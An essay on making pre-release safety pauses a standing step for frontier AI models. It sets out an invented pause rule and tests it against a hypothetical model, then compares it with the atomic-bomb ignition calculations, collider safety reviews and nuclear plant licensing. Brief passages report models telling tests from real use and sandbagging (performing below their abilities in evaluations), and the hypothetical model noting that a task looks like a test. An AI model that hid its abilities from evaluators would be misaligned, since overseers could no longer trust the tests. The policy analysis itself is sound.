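# Making a safety pause before release a standing step for frontier AI models

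## What a pause before release is, and what would make it a standing step

A pre-release pause is a period when a company holds back a finished or nearly finished artificial intelligence (AI) model so that someone can check whether it could cause a catastrophe. Several leading developers held models back in 2026, some voluntarily and some at a government's request. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in November that it had paused the general release of new ones, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). So far, pauses have differed from one model to the next in who required them, how long they lasted, and what the company had to show before release. A standing step for every sufficiently capable model would settle these terms in advance, but only if companies still followed it when waiting became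 expensive.

### Models, releases and checks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest flagship of one of the largest developers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That definition suits a rule requiring a pause less well, because someone would have to judge a model possibly dangerous before the rule applied, and the pause is largely meant for making that judgement.

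Release means making a model available outside the company. This includes opening a chatbot to all subscribers and putting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run it) online for download, which the developer cannot undo. In a limited release, only selected customers get the model. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its next model, with approval customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). In September, Google gave a restricted group access to Gemini 4 Argon but kept it from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

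Internal use is a company's use of its own model before release, such as writing the code for the next one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run internal versions with fewer restrictions, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions launch training runs or change experimental code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the companies that build the most advanced future systems will use them internally first. A company can therefore pause a model's public release and still make full use of it internally.

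Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, through misuse of a model or loss of control over it. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen poses such a risk. Companies and legislatures define catastrophic risk differently. METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models), compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found some overlap. The dangers that recur most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

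An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an evaluation for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without. The evaluators measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. A safeguard stops people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen.

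### Ad hoc, conditional and standing pauses

A chief executive who reads a worrying test result on Friday and postpones Monday's launch has imposed an ad hoc pause. No rule required it, and another executive with the same result might have gone ahead.

A conditional pause is one that a written rule requires only if a stated danger sign appears. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set such conditions for halting deployment. The weakness of these rules is that they trigger no pause if nobody detects the sign. Anderljung and colleagues observe that new abilities can arise unpredictably and stay hidden without intensive testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their abilities in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging.

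A standing pause applies to every model of a defined class, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Its main drawback is that harmless models have to wait too, but nobody has to raise an alarm or win an argument against a launch date to get a model checked. In practice, a conditional pause can be hard to tell from a standing one, since a company may test every model before release and stop only on a bad result. This routine amounts to a standing pause only if the company cannot release the model until the tests are complete and someone has accepted the outcome.

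All of these concern a model that already exists or nearly does. A general moratorium on AI development would stop companies from building such models at all, so it is consistent to reject a moratorium and still want a pause before release. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes an Anthropic research report from June as an appeal to the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he says safety depends in part on developers being "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

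A delay in starting to train a model is different again, because there is nothing yet to test. News coverage has blurred the difference between this and a delayed release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delayed release, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Within about a week in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed the release of another, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Some critics think a pause just before release is not early enough. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, argues that testing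 before release cannot cover the main risks and that states should step in before anyone develops the most dangerous systems. The disagreement is about when the danger starts, since a check before release can keep a model from giving strangers a pathogen recipe but comes too late to stop a model from escaping during training.

### The parts of a standing pause

Any rule for a standing pause has to settle seven things. An invented rule might settle them like this:

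| Component | What it settles | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models must wait | Any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, from a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Clock | When the wait starts and how long it lasts | From the first day of internal use; at least 60 days, with no upper limit |
| Tests | What the evaluators examine | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and the strength of safeguards |
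| Release condition | What someone must show before the pause ends | For each danger, that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards withstand expert attack |
| Stop authority | Who can keep the model from release | A public safety agency |
| Override | Who can lift a stop, and how | A minister, in writing, with published reasons |
| Visibility | What outsiders can see | The start date, a summary of the results, the decision and any override |

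Larch, a hypothetical model, took thirty times the threshold to train and has a large developer, so the rule covers it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a two-part test of this form to the US Congress in June 2026, with the same number of operations and a choice between a revenue and a spending threshold. Such a test is easy to apply, but developers could avoid it. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers can also raise a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A smaller model from the same developer might match Larch this way while staying under the training threshold, and so be released without a pause.

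Under the invented rule, the clock starts on 1 March, when engineers put Larch to internal use. If it started only when the company announced a launch, Larch could spend the spring helping to build its successor before anyone checked it. The rule still lets Larch work inside the company while the public waits. A stricter rule would add a wait before that work too. Anthropic plans to experiment with a similar measure, a two-week delay before using frontier models to train others, according to CyberScoop. Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep adjusting internal systems without the fixed versions that customers demand. Tests run on Larch in March may not describe the model in use by May, so the rule also needs to specify which changes restart the clock.

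On day 20 the evaluators find that novices with access to Larch complete far more of a simulated pathogen task than novices without it. Larch's release is already paused, so this result doesn't trigger the pause, as it would under a conditional rule, but affects whether Larch meets the condition for release. The developer adds a filter, outside experts break it in two days, the developer strengthens it, and the second version holds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in general terms in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. After each new safeguard, the developer reassesses the risk and, if it is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts deployment, or recalls a model already on the market.

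The results of the tests for loss of control are less clear. The tests found nothing alarming, but Larch's written reasoning contains remarks that the task looks like a test. Larch would pass under a rule that allowed release unless someone had shown a danger, but the invented rule requires the developer to show that the ability is absent or the safeguards hold, so Larch stays on hold. A developer can try to meet such a requirement with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create false confidence where risks are hard to model. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers make such decisions before release, and Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate them.

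By day 60 the developer considers its evidence good enough and the agency does not. Because the agency holds stop authority, the developer cannot release Larch. If the agency could only advise, Larch would go out on day 61 with the same tests and the same doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified a related gap in a proposed US framework, in which the government evaluator could not block deployment and a deadline let developers ship if the evaluator ran late. A pause with that deadline depends on the evaluator having enough staff to finish on time. The invented rule sets no maximum length for the pause, so the burden of slow testing falls on the developer instead of the public, and the developer can fairly complain if the agency dawdles.

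On day 70 a rival releases a comparable model, and Larch's developer asks the minister for an override. There are good reasons to allow overrides. Hospitals under cyberattack might need Larch to find the flaws in their software, and a rule without exceptions could be abandoned altogether in such an emergency. But if the minister can grant overrides quietly, the agency's authority to stop a release means little. Requiring the minister to publish reasons still allows overrides, but makes them somewhat embarrassing to grant.

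Visibility matters for the other parts as well. A public release leaves traces in user reports, press coverage and outside research, but Kwon and Casper stress that internal use leaves none that a regulator can see independently. If engineers had started using Larch in January but reported 1 March as the start date, only an inspector or an employee could have exposed the false date.

### Why a promise to wait is hard to believe

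A pause is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect that the company will keep it even when doing so is against its interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible if other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. That definition is too weak for a safety measure, because a company with a good reputation can convince others that it will keep a pause it would actually drop under pressure.

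Suppose that a further six weeks of waiting would cost Larch's developer $300 million in sales, and would lower by one in a thousand the chance of a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected saving to the world is $1 billion, more than three times the cost. The developer, however, cannot lose more than it is worth, say $100 billion, so its own expected saving is at most $100 million. On that arithmetic it releases. More generally, let *p* be the reduction in the chance of disaster, *H* the harm, *W* the worth of the company and *C* the cost of waiting. Whenever *pW* < *C* < *pH*, the wait is worth its price to the world and not to the company. (The sum leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which could tip a close case the other way.)

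Timing makes this worse, because a developer is praised as soon as it promises to pause but doesn't bear the burden until the model is ready for release. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the temptation to seek the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. The benefit of waiting is also hard to see, since the outcome looks the same whether the pause prevented a disaster or Larch was harmless all along. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one.

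Amodei argues that caution also benefits the company. He reports that recruits have joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices once candidates told them so. In the terms above, a reputational gain *R* would make waiting worthwhile for the company when *pW* + *R* > *C*. This is plausible for practices that are inexpensive and publicly visible. But Amodei is an interested party, and he gives no figure for *R*. To protect the pauses that matter most, *R* would have to grow with the cost of delay.

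### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Other dangerous industries have had required stops for decades, long enough to see some hold and others fail. This history is the longest record we have, but it cannot show that AI tests are good enough to base a stop on. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable standards of reliability, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI.

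The AI models that companies have already held back are closer precedents, and they show that developers are sometimes willing to wait despite the disadvantages. But they are a skewed sample, because outsiders hear about the pauses that companies announce and seldom about releases that went ahead over an internal objection. A company that chose when to pause may also act differently when a pause would come at a bad time.

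Company policies and laws establish what someone has promised or must do, but showing what they did takes separate evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether 15 companies have kept commitments they made from 2023 onwards, including one to ensure that products are safe before public release. Studies of the tests can show how long a useful check takes and what it misses, but someone must still be willing to act on the result, however good the test is.

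Formal models, like the Larch sum, use assumed payoffs to predict who waits and who races. They show which assumption the conclusion depends on, but they are a poor way to estimate its value. Ziosi and colleagues point out, for example, that there are no relevant historical data from which to estimate the risk of loss of control. Opinion surveys measure how many people want a mandatory pause, which is relevant to whether a legislature would pass one but hardly relevant to whether a company would comply.

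## Checking for a global catastrophe before a first test: the atomic bomb and particle colliders

Physicists have twice had to consider, before running an experiment, whether it might destroy the world. During the Second World War, the designers of the atomic bomb wondered whether it would set the air on fire. From 1999, critics of two particle colliders, machines that smash subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light, feared that a collision could consume the Earth. In both cases, physicists responded with calculations, and work on the projects continued in the meantime.

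### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 about eight physicists were working on bomb design at Berkeley, California, when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller worried that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air around them until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told this story in 1991 to John Horgan, who published it in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

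At Los Alamos, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem more carefully. The best-known version of this work is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller from August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test, Trinity. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, and Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity.

LA-602 compares the energy that heated air would gain and lose. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. Nobody had measured the fusion rate, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei reacted essentially whenever they touched, and they used a high figure for the energy released.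 (When experimenters fired neutrons at nitrogen, the reactions peaked at about a sixteenth of the size that LA-602 assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen.) The air loses energy because hot nuclei pass it to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists found no temperature at which the gain caught up with the loss and the air could ignite. In the words of the abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

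The safety margin was the ratio of energy losses to energy gains, and it shrank as the air got hotter. At the top of the range, around a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about double the gains, which the three physicists found disquieting. They had further reason for confidence because heating enough air to that temperature would take bombs far bigger than any then under consideration. In so large a fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, through a form of the scattering that Compton had discovered.

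Even so, they left open a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled, as Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory published a fuller analysis showing that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. By then the nuclear powers had been testing hydrogen bombs for more than a quarter of a century.

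### Compton's three in a million

The story's most famous number comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, under the title "The bomb—the end of the world?". According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton had decided to proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The estimate supposedly came out slightly lower. Horgan instead gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

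Neither number can have come from LA-602, which, as Kent points out, contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe disputed the figure at least twice, on grounds that are hard to reconcile. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, replying to Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with human survival. That is a fair inference about what Compton said in 1959, but it is weak evidence that he applied any numerical limit during the war.

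There was no pause, and Bethe's account doesn't mention anyone stopping work to wait for the answer. At most, Compton had in mind pausing if the risk exceeded a certain limit, with the project's own staff checking the risk against it. He is not known to have written that limit down. Nobody outside the project had to approve the test, whereas nuclear plants later needed a regulator's approval to start up. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton, who could have raised the alarm at the top of the project, was relying on what others told him.

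Some doubt survived until the Trinity test, where Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science, thought for a moment that it had, because the flash lasted longer than he expected. In 1946, before a planned underwater explosion, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about the sea. He admitted he was no nuclear physicist, but warned that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". His letter reached General Groves, who had run the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

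The laboratory that got the calculation about the air right later made a serious error in predicting the yield of a hydrogen bomb, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites as a warning. The United States exploded the bomb on 1 March 1954 in the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. They understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

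An error of that size would have used up the smallest safety margin in LA-602. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo designers were trying to predict a yield, while Konopinski and his co-authors wanted an upper limit and deliberately inflated every uncertain quantity. But inflating the reactions included in a calculation gives little protection against one that was left out.

### Who reviewed the colliders

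The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was nearly ready to start in 1999 when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, describes what followed. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that black holes were not credible, but he mentioned another possibility, "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of a different form of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek called that disaster implausible too, but newspapers reported it. Within the month, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

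They delivered it in September. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, makes a theoretical argument and an observational one. The theoretical argument is that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four separate conditions, each of which experts think unlikely. The observational argument is that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, in collisions much like those in a collider. The reviewers count about 10²⁸ relevant collisions. They saw "no reason to delay" the machine.

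Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. They argued that dangerous strangelets made in space would end up inside stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how easily such strangelets can form. CERN was planning similar collisions, so they too had a stake in the answer.

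Kent objected to what these reviewers counted as safe. The CERN group put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten years below 2 in 100 million and treated that as ample reassurance. Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that a collider certain to kill 120 people would never have received permission, so a bound at that level could not be reassuring by itself. By Kent's reckoning, the first version of the Brookhaven report found "a comfortable margin of error" in a bound of about 1 in 10,000. The Brookhaven group withdrew such remarks after he objected, and the revised report expressly declines to decide what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

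De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He had a point, because these figures are upper bounds, and Kent himself accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. But anyone who offers an upper bound as sufficient reassurance must be willing to accept a risk that high. Kent compared this with a British standard for nuclear waste, which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Scaled up to the whole of humanity, the standard would require a risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The colliders had safety assessments but no agreed limit on risk that they had to meet before running, which would be the release condition in a pre-release pause. Kent proposed agreeing on a limit before any particular experiment was in question, and including people with no stake in the experiment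 in the debate.

CERN reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) twice. The RHIC reviewers had called an accelerator powerful enough to make black holes "a pipe dream", but in 2001 physicists suggested that the LHC might make one every second if space had extra dimensions. CERN's director-general appointed a panel of six, described as independent although one worked at CERN. In 2003 the panel concluded that any such black holes would evaporate at once. Nobody had observed this happening, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the idea, co-wrote a paper that called whether black holes evaporate an open question.

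CERN set up a second safety group in 2007. *The Black Hole Case* identifies all five members as physicists from CERN's own theory division, though the revised report lists a different affiliation for one of them. Their main new evidence was a paper that one member, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California. Giddings and Mangano dropped the assumption that black holes evaporate and examined what stable ones would do. Without that assumption, the Earth's survival was not enough to show that the collider was safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might linger. But very dense stars would trap even the fast ones, and they found eight white dwarfs whose survival was evidence against the danger.

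The wording about the LHC's safety grew firmer at each step up the hierarchy. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the report of the group of five, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues saw "no conceivable danger". CERN's scientific policy committee then declared that the work excluded any possibility of danger. Bethe's wording about the atomic bomb had also grown firmer. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was writing that there had been "no chance whatever".

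CERN made the paper and the report public only after the committee had approved them, a few months before the collider was due to start. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a critique within seven weeks and proposed raising the collider's power in small steps. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points nineteen days later, about a week before the planned start. *The Black Hole Case* concludes that laboratories commissioned safety arguments in response to press attention and published them to fit the machine's schedule. Particle physicists also had a strong reason to avoid admitting doubt, because in 1993 the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, ending many careers.

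### When the safety argument may be wrong

None of this proves that the reviewers were mistaken, and most physicists would say they were plainly right. Ord and colleagues ask something narrower: how much comfort should a very small probability give, when the people who calculated it can make mistakes? Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report can offer only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. The chance that matters is

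P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose too that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Then:

- if the argument is sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about 10⁻⁹
- if it is flawed: 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷
- in total: about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 1 in 10 million

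The true risk is about a hundred times the published one, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help. If the physicists refined their figure from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for the last input as well, and get just over 1 in a million.)

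A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a safety argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They divide a safety argument into theory, model and calculations, any of which can fail, as the model did for Castle Bravo. The CERN theorists' strangelet analysis takes about thirty steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

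The RHIC argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still found a risk of less than 1 in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

That outcome bears on P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues observe that the assumptions needed to defeat their cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. On that view, a flaw in the proof is not evidence of danger, and P(X|not A) might be minute. In the worked example, the flaw term dominates only if P(X|not A) is above about 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues reply that such a low value needs its own argument. For the LHC, they calculate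 that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw were as low as 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without substantive support.

Ord and colleagues say the same reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, because with no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also accept that independent arguments reduce the risk of error, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for using several, so that if one fails, the next still applies. But the formula does rule out taking comfort from extremely low risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano once spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, the only question left is how likely it is to be wrong.

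### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 2025 Tegmark applied this precedent to AI, proposing that before companies build a very powerful AI, they calculate its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. Publishing the figure would at least let outsiders challenge it. The name is awkward, though, because nobody has found a calculation behind Compton's own number.

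A Compton constant for AI would have much less theory and evidence behind it than LA-602 did. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know how fast nitrogen fuses, but they knew enough about nuclei and radiation to calculate an upper limit on the energy gained and compare it with the energy lost. The collider physicists could point to the Moon and white dwarfs, which had survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. AI developers have no equation that limits what a model can do, and no comparably long record of frontier models to study. They have tests of particular models, which can miss an ability or tendency that shows up later.

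*Probing the Improbable* presents its formula as most useful when the stated risk is extremely small. When the underlying theory is weak, the formula is also useful for much larger risks. For example, a developer's safety case might put the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed, and a flawed case would mean a risk of 1 in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 900, some eleven times the stated figure. These inputs are invented, but a 10% chance of a serious flaw is not unreasonable for a field whose methods are a few years old.

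*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such numbers can be useful even without real statistics, because people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgement. It compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle was lost. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either, so the paper calls the difference one of degree. It also denies that worrying about AI means giving in to fears about tiny probabilities, since the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. These are good reasons to take a warning seriously, but they help less in deciding whether a given model has passed, because expert estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred will fall on both sides of almost any limit.

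Physicists also had no need to repeat their analysis before each test once Weaver and Wood had ruled out ignition for any bomb on Earth, because nitrogen behaves the same way every time. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so it needs its own check even if the predecessor was found to be safe.

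## Nuclear plants and the 1958 to 1961 test moratorium: a required stop and a voluntary one

Unlike the physicists at Trinity, a company that builds a nuclear power reactor in the United States today needs outside permission to start it. It cannot load the fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, finds that the plant meets conditions set years earlier. The pause in nuclear weapons testing that began in late 1958 was voluntary. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing only because each had said it would, and in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with two days' notice.

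### How a US reactor gets permission to start

US utilities used to need one permit to build a reactor and then, when they had built most of it, a separate licence to run it. A dispute at the second stage could strand a finished plant. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence for building and running a plant, which moves most of the argument to the start. It works in four steps:

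1. The company submits its design, site and operating plans. NRC staff review them, an independent committee of experts advises, and opponents can ask for a hearing.
2. The NRC writes into the licence a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with the result that counts as a pass. Under the regulation, which appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, passing them all must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant as licensed and will run it that way.
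3. During construction, the company carries out the tests and notifies the NRC as it passes them. The NRC reviews the notices and inspects some of the work.
4. When the list is complete, the NRC decides whether to make a formal finding. Under section 52.103(g) of Title 10, also in the eCFR, the company "shall not operate the facility until the Commission makes a finding" that it has met the criteria. Loading fuel counts as operating.

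Every item on the list is necessary, so one failed test keeps the plant shut. The list is also sufficient, so the company knows from the day it gets the licence what will be enough, and NRC staff cannot easily demand something extra in the final week.

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to go through the whole procedure. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, received the licence in February 2012, nearly four years after applying. According to PR Newswire's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirms Unit 3 meets strict nuclear safety*, the company submitted papers on 29 July 2022 showing that it had satisfied all 398 items then on the list. On 1 August, NRC staff told the commissioners in a memo, *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (2022), that the operating programmes due before fuel loading were in place or on track. The agency made its finding on 3 August in a letter, *Finding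 That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met* (2022). Southern Nuclear loaded the fuel in October, and the reactor entered commercial service on 31 July 2023. The NRC had made the same finding for its twin, Unit 4, three days earlier.

The NRC gave permission five days after receiving the last papers. It could act that quickly because Southern Nuclear had been sending notices throughout construction. A single NRC announcement lists dozens of completed items by number. The stop was certain to happen, but most of the checking was done before the plant reached it.

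The finding relied heavily on the company's own tests. The NRC (2022) based it mainly on its staff's review of the company's notifications and their inspection of related work. A company that falsified a result might get it past selective inspections. The procedure also has a very short record, since only Vogtle's two new units have reached this stage. Both passed, so the NRC has not yet used this rule to keep a finished plant shut.

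Some evidence suggests that the rule holds when waiting is expensive. Industrial Info Resources reported that by 2022 the two units were years late and their estimated cost had reached $32 billion to $34 billion. If Unit 3 had tied up $15 billion at 5% interest, each day of waiting would have cost about $2 million. Southern Nuclear still did not load fuel before the finding. Loading it earlier would have broken federal law and put the licence at risk.

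### Readiness reviews and hold points

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, most of which the NRC does not license. The department requires a readiness review before one of them starts up. The current rules are in its Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), which took effect in August.

The contractor that runs the facility should notify the department at least 90 days before the review and submit a plan for it. The review normally takes three weeks. The team spends the first week reviewing documents, the second on site interviewing staff and watching them work, and the third writing its report. If members disagree, the report includes a section for minority opinions. No one directly responsible for the facility can lead the team.

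The team sorts the problems it finds by whether they can wait. The contractor must fix a pre-start finding before the facility starts. A post-start finding concerns a longer-term weakness, and the facility can start before it is fixed if there is an approved plan to correct it. A fire pump that fails its test would presumably be a pre-start finding, and a training programme likely to fall behind next year would be a post-start one. The Secretary of Energy, or someone the Secretary designates, must authorise a reactor's first start in a written memorandum. Sorting findings this way makes a strict stop easier to accept, because reviewers can record a minor problem without holding up the whole facility, but it also creates a temptation to label serious problems as minor.

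An earlier version of the Department of Energy's order warned managers not to use these reviews as "tools of line management to achieve readiness". The contractor was supposed to be ready before the review team arrived. In the earlier example, Larch's developer used its pause both to get ready and to have its readiness checked, repairing a filter while the evaluators waited to test it again.

The department's reviewers are less independent than the NRC's, since they work for the organisation that wants the facility running. When a contractor restarts a facility after a major modification, or after more than 24 months of shutdown, its own team normally does the review and its own senior official gives permission. But if department officials ordered the shutdown for safety reasons, the department decides whether to restart the facility. The order also covers fewer categories of facility than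 its previous version, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), which applied to a third, less hazardous category.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses hold points throughout the life of a nuclear project. These are stages beyond which an operator may not proceed without ONR's permission. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes two kinds. Some rest on powers in the site licence, and ignoring one is a criminal offence. For example, ONR says that under Licence Condition 21(8), an operator that has received notice from the regulator must submit its safety case and wait for consent before starting the plant. Others are administrative arrangements that the operator offers. They have no statutory force, but ONR can use its legal powers if the operator disregards one. An AI company's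 promise to hold back a model resembles this second kind, except that it may have no legal power behind it.

ONR and the operator can list the hold points in advance and agree on what will release them. ONR typically advises operators to plan on three months for each. It also asks them to submit their evidence early enough that ONR does not delay the project.

Some hold points come during construction, before there is any radioactive material on site, because ONR wants to judge a design while the operator can still change it. Thickening a wall costs far more after the concrete has set than at the drawing stage, and by then the operator can argue that the improvement is no longer worth the money. A developer with a finished AI model can make the same argument about any flaw that only retraining would fix.

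In 2022, ONR refused a site licence for Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, over its shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land (The Construction Index, *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*). It granted the licence after the company resolved both issues, but the company still needed separate permission to start nuclear construction.

### Why operators treat these stops as normal

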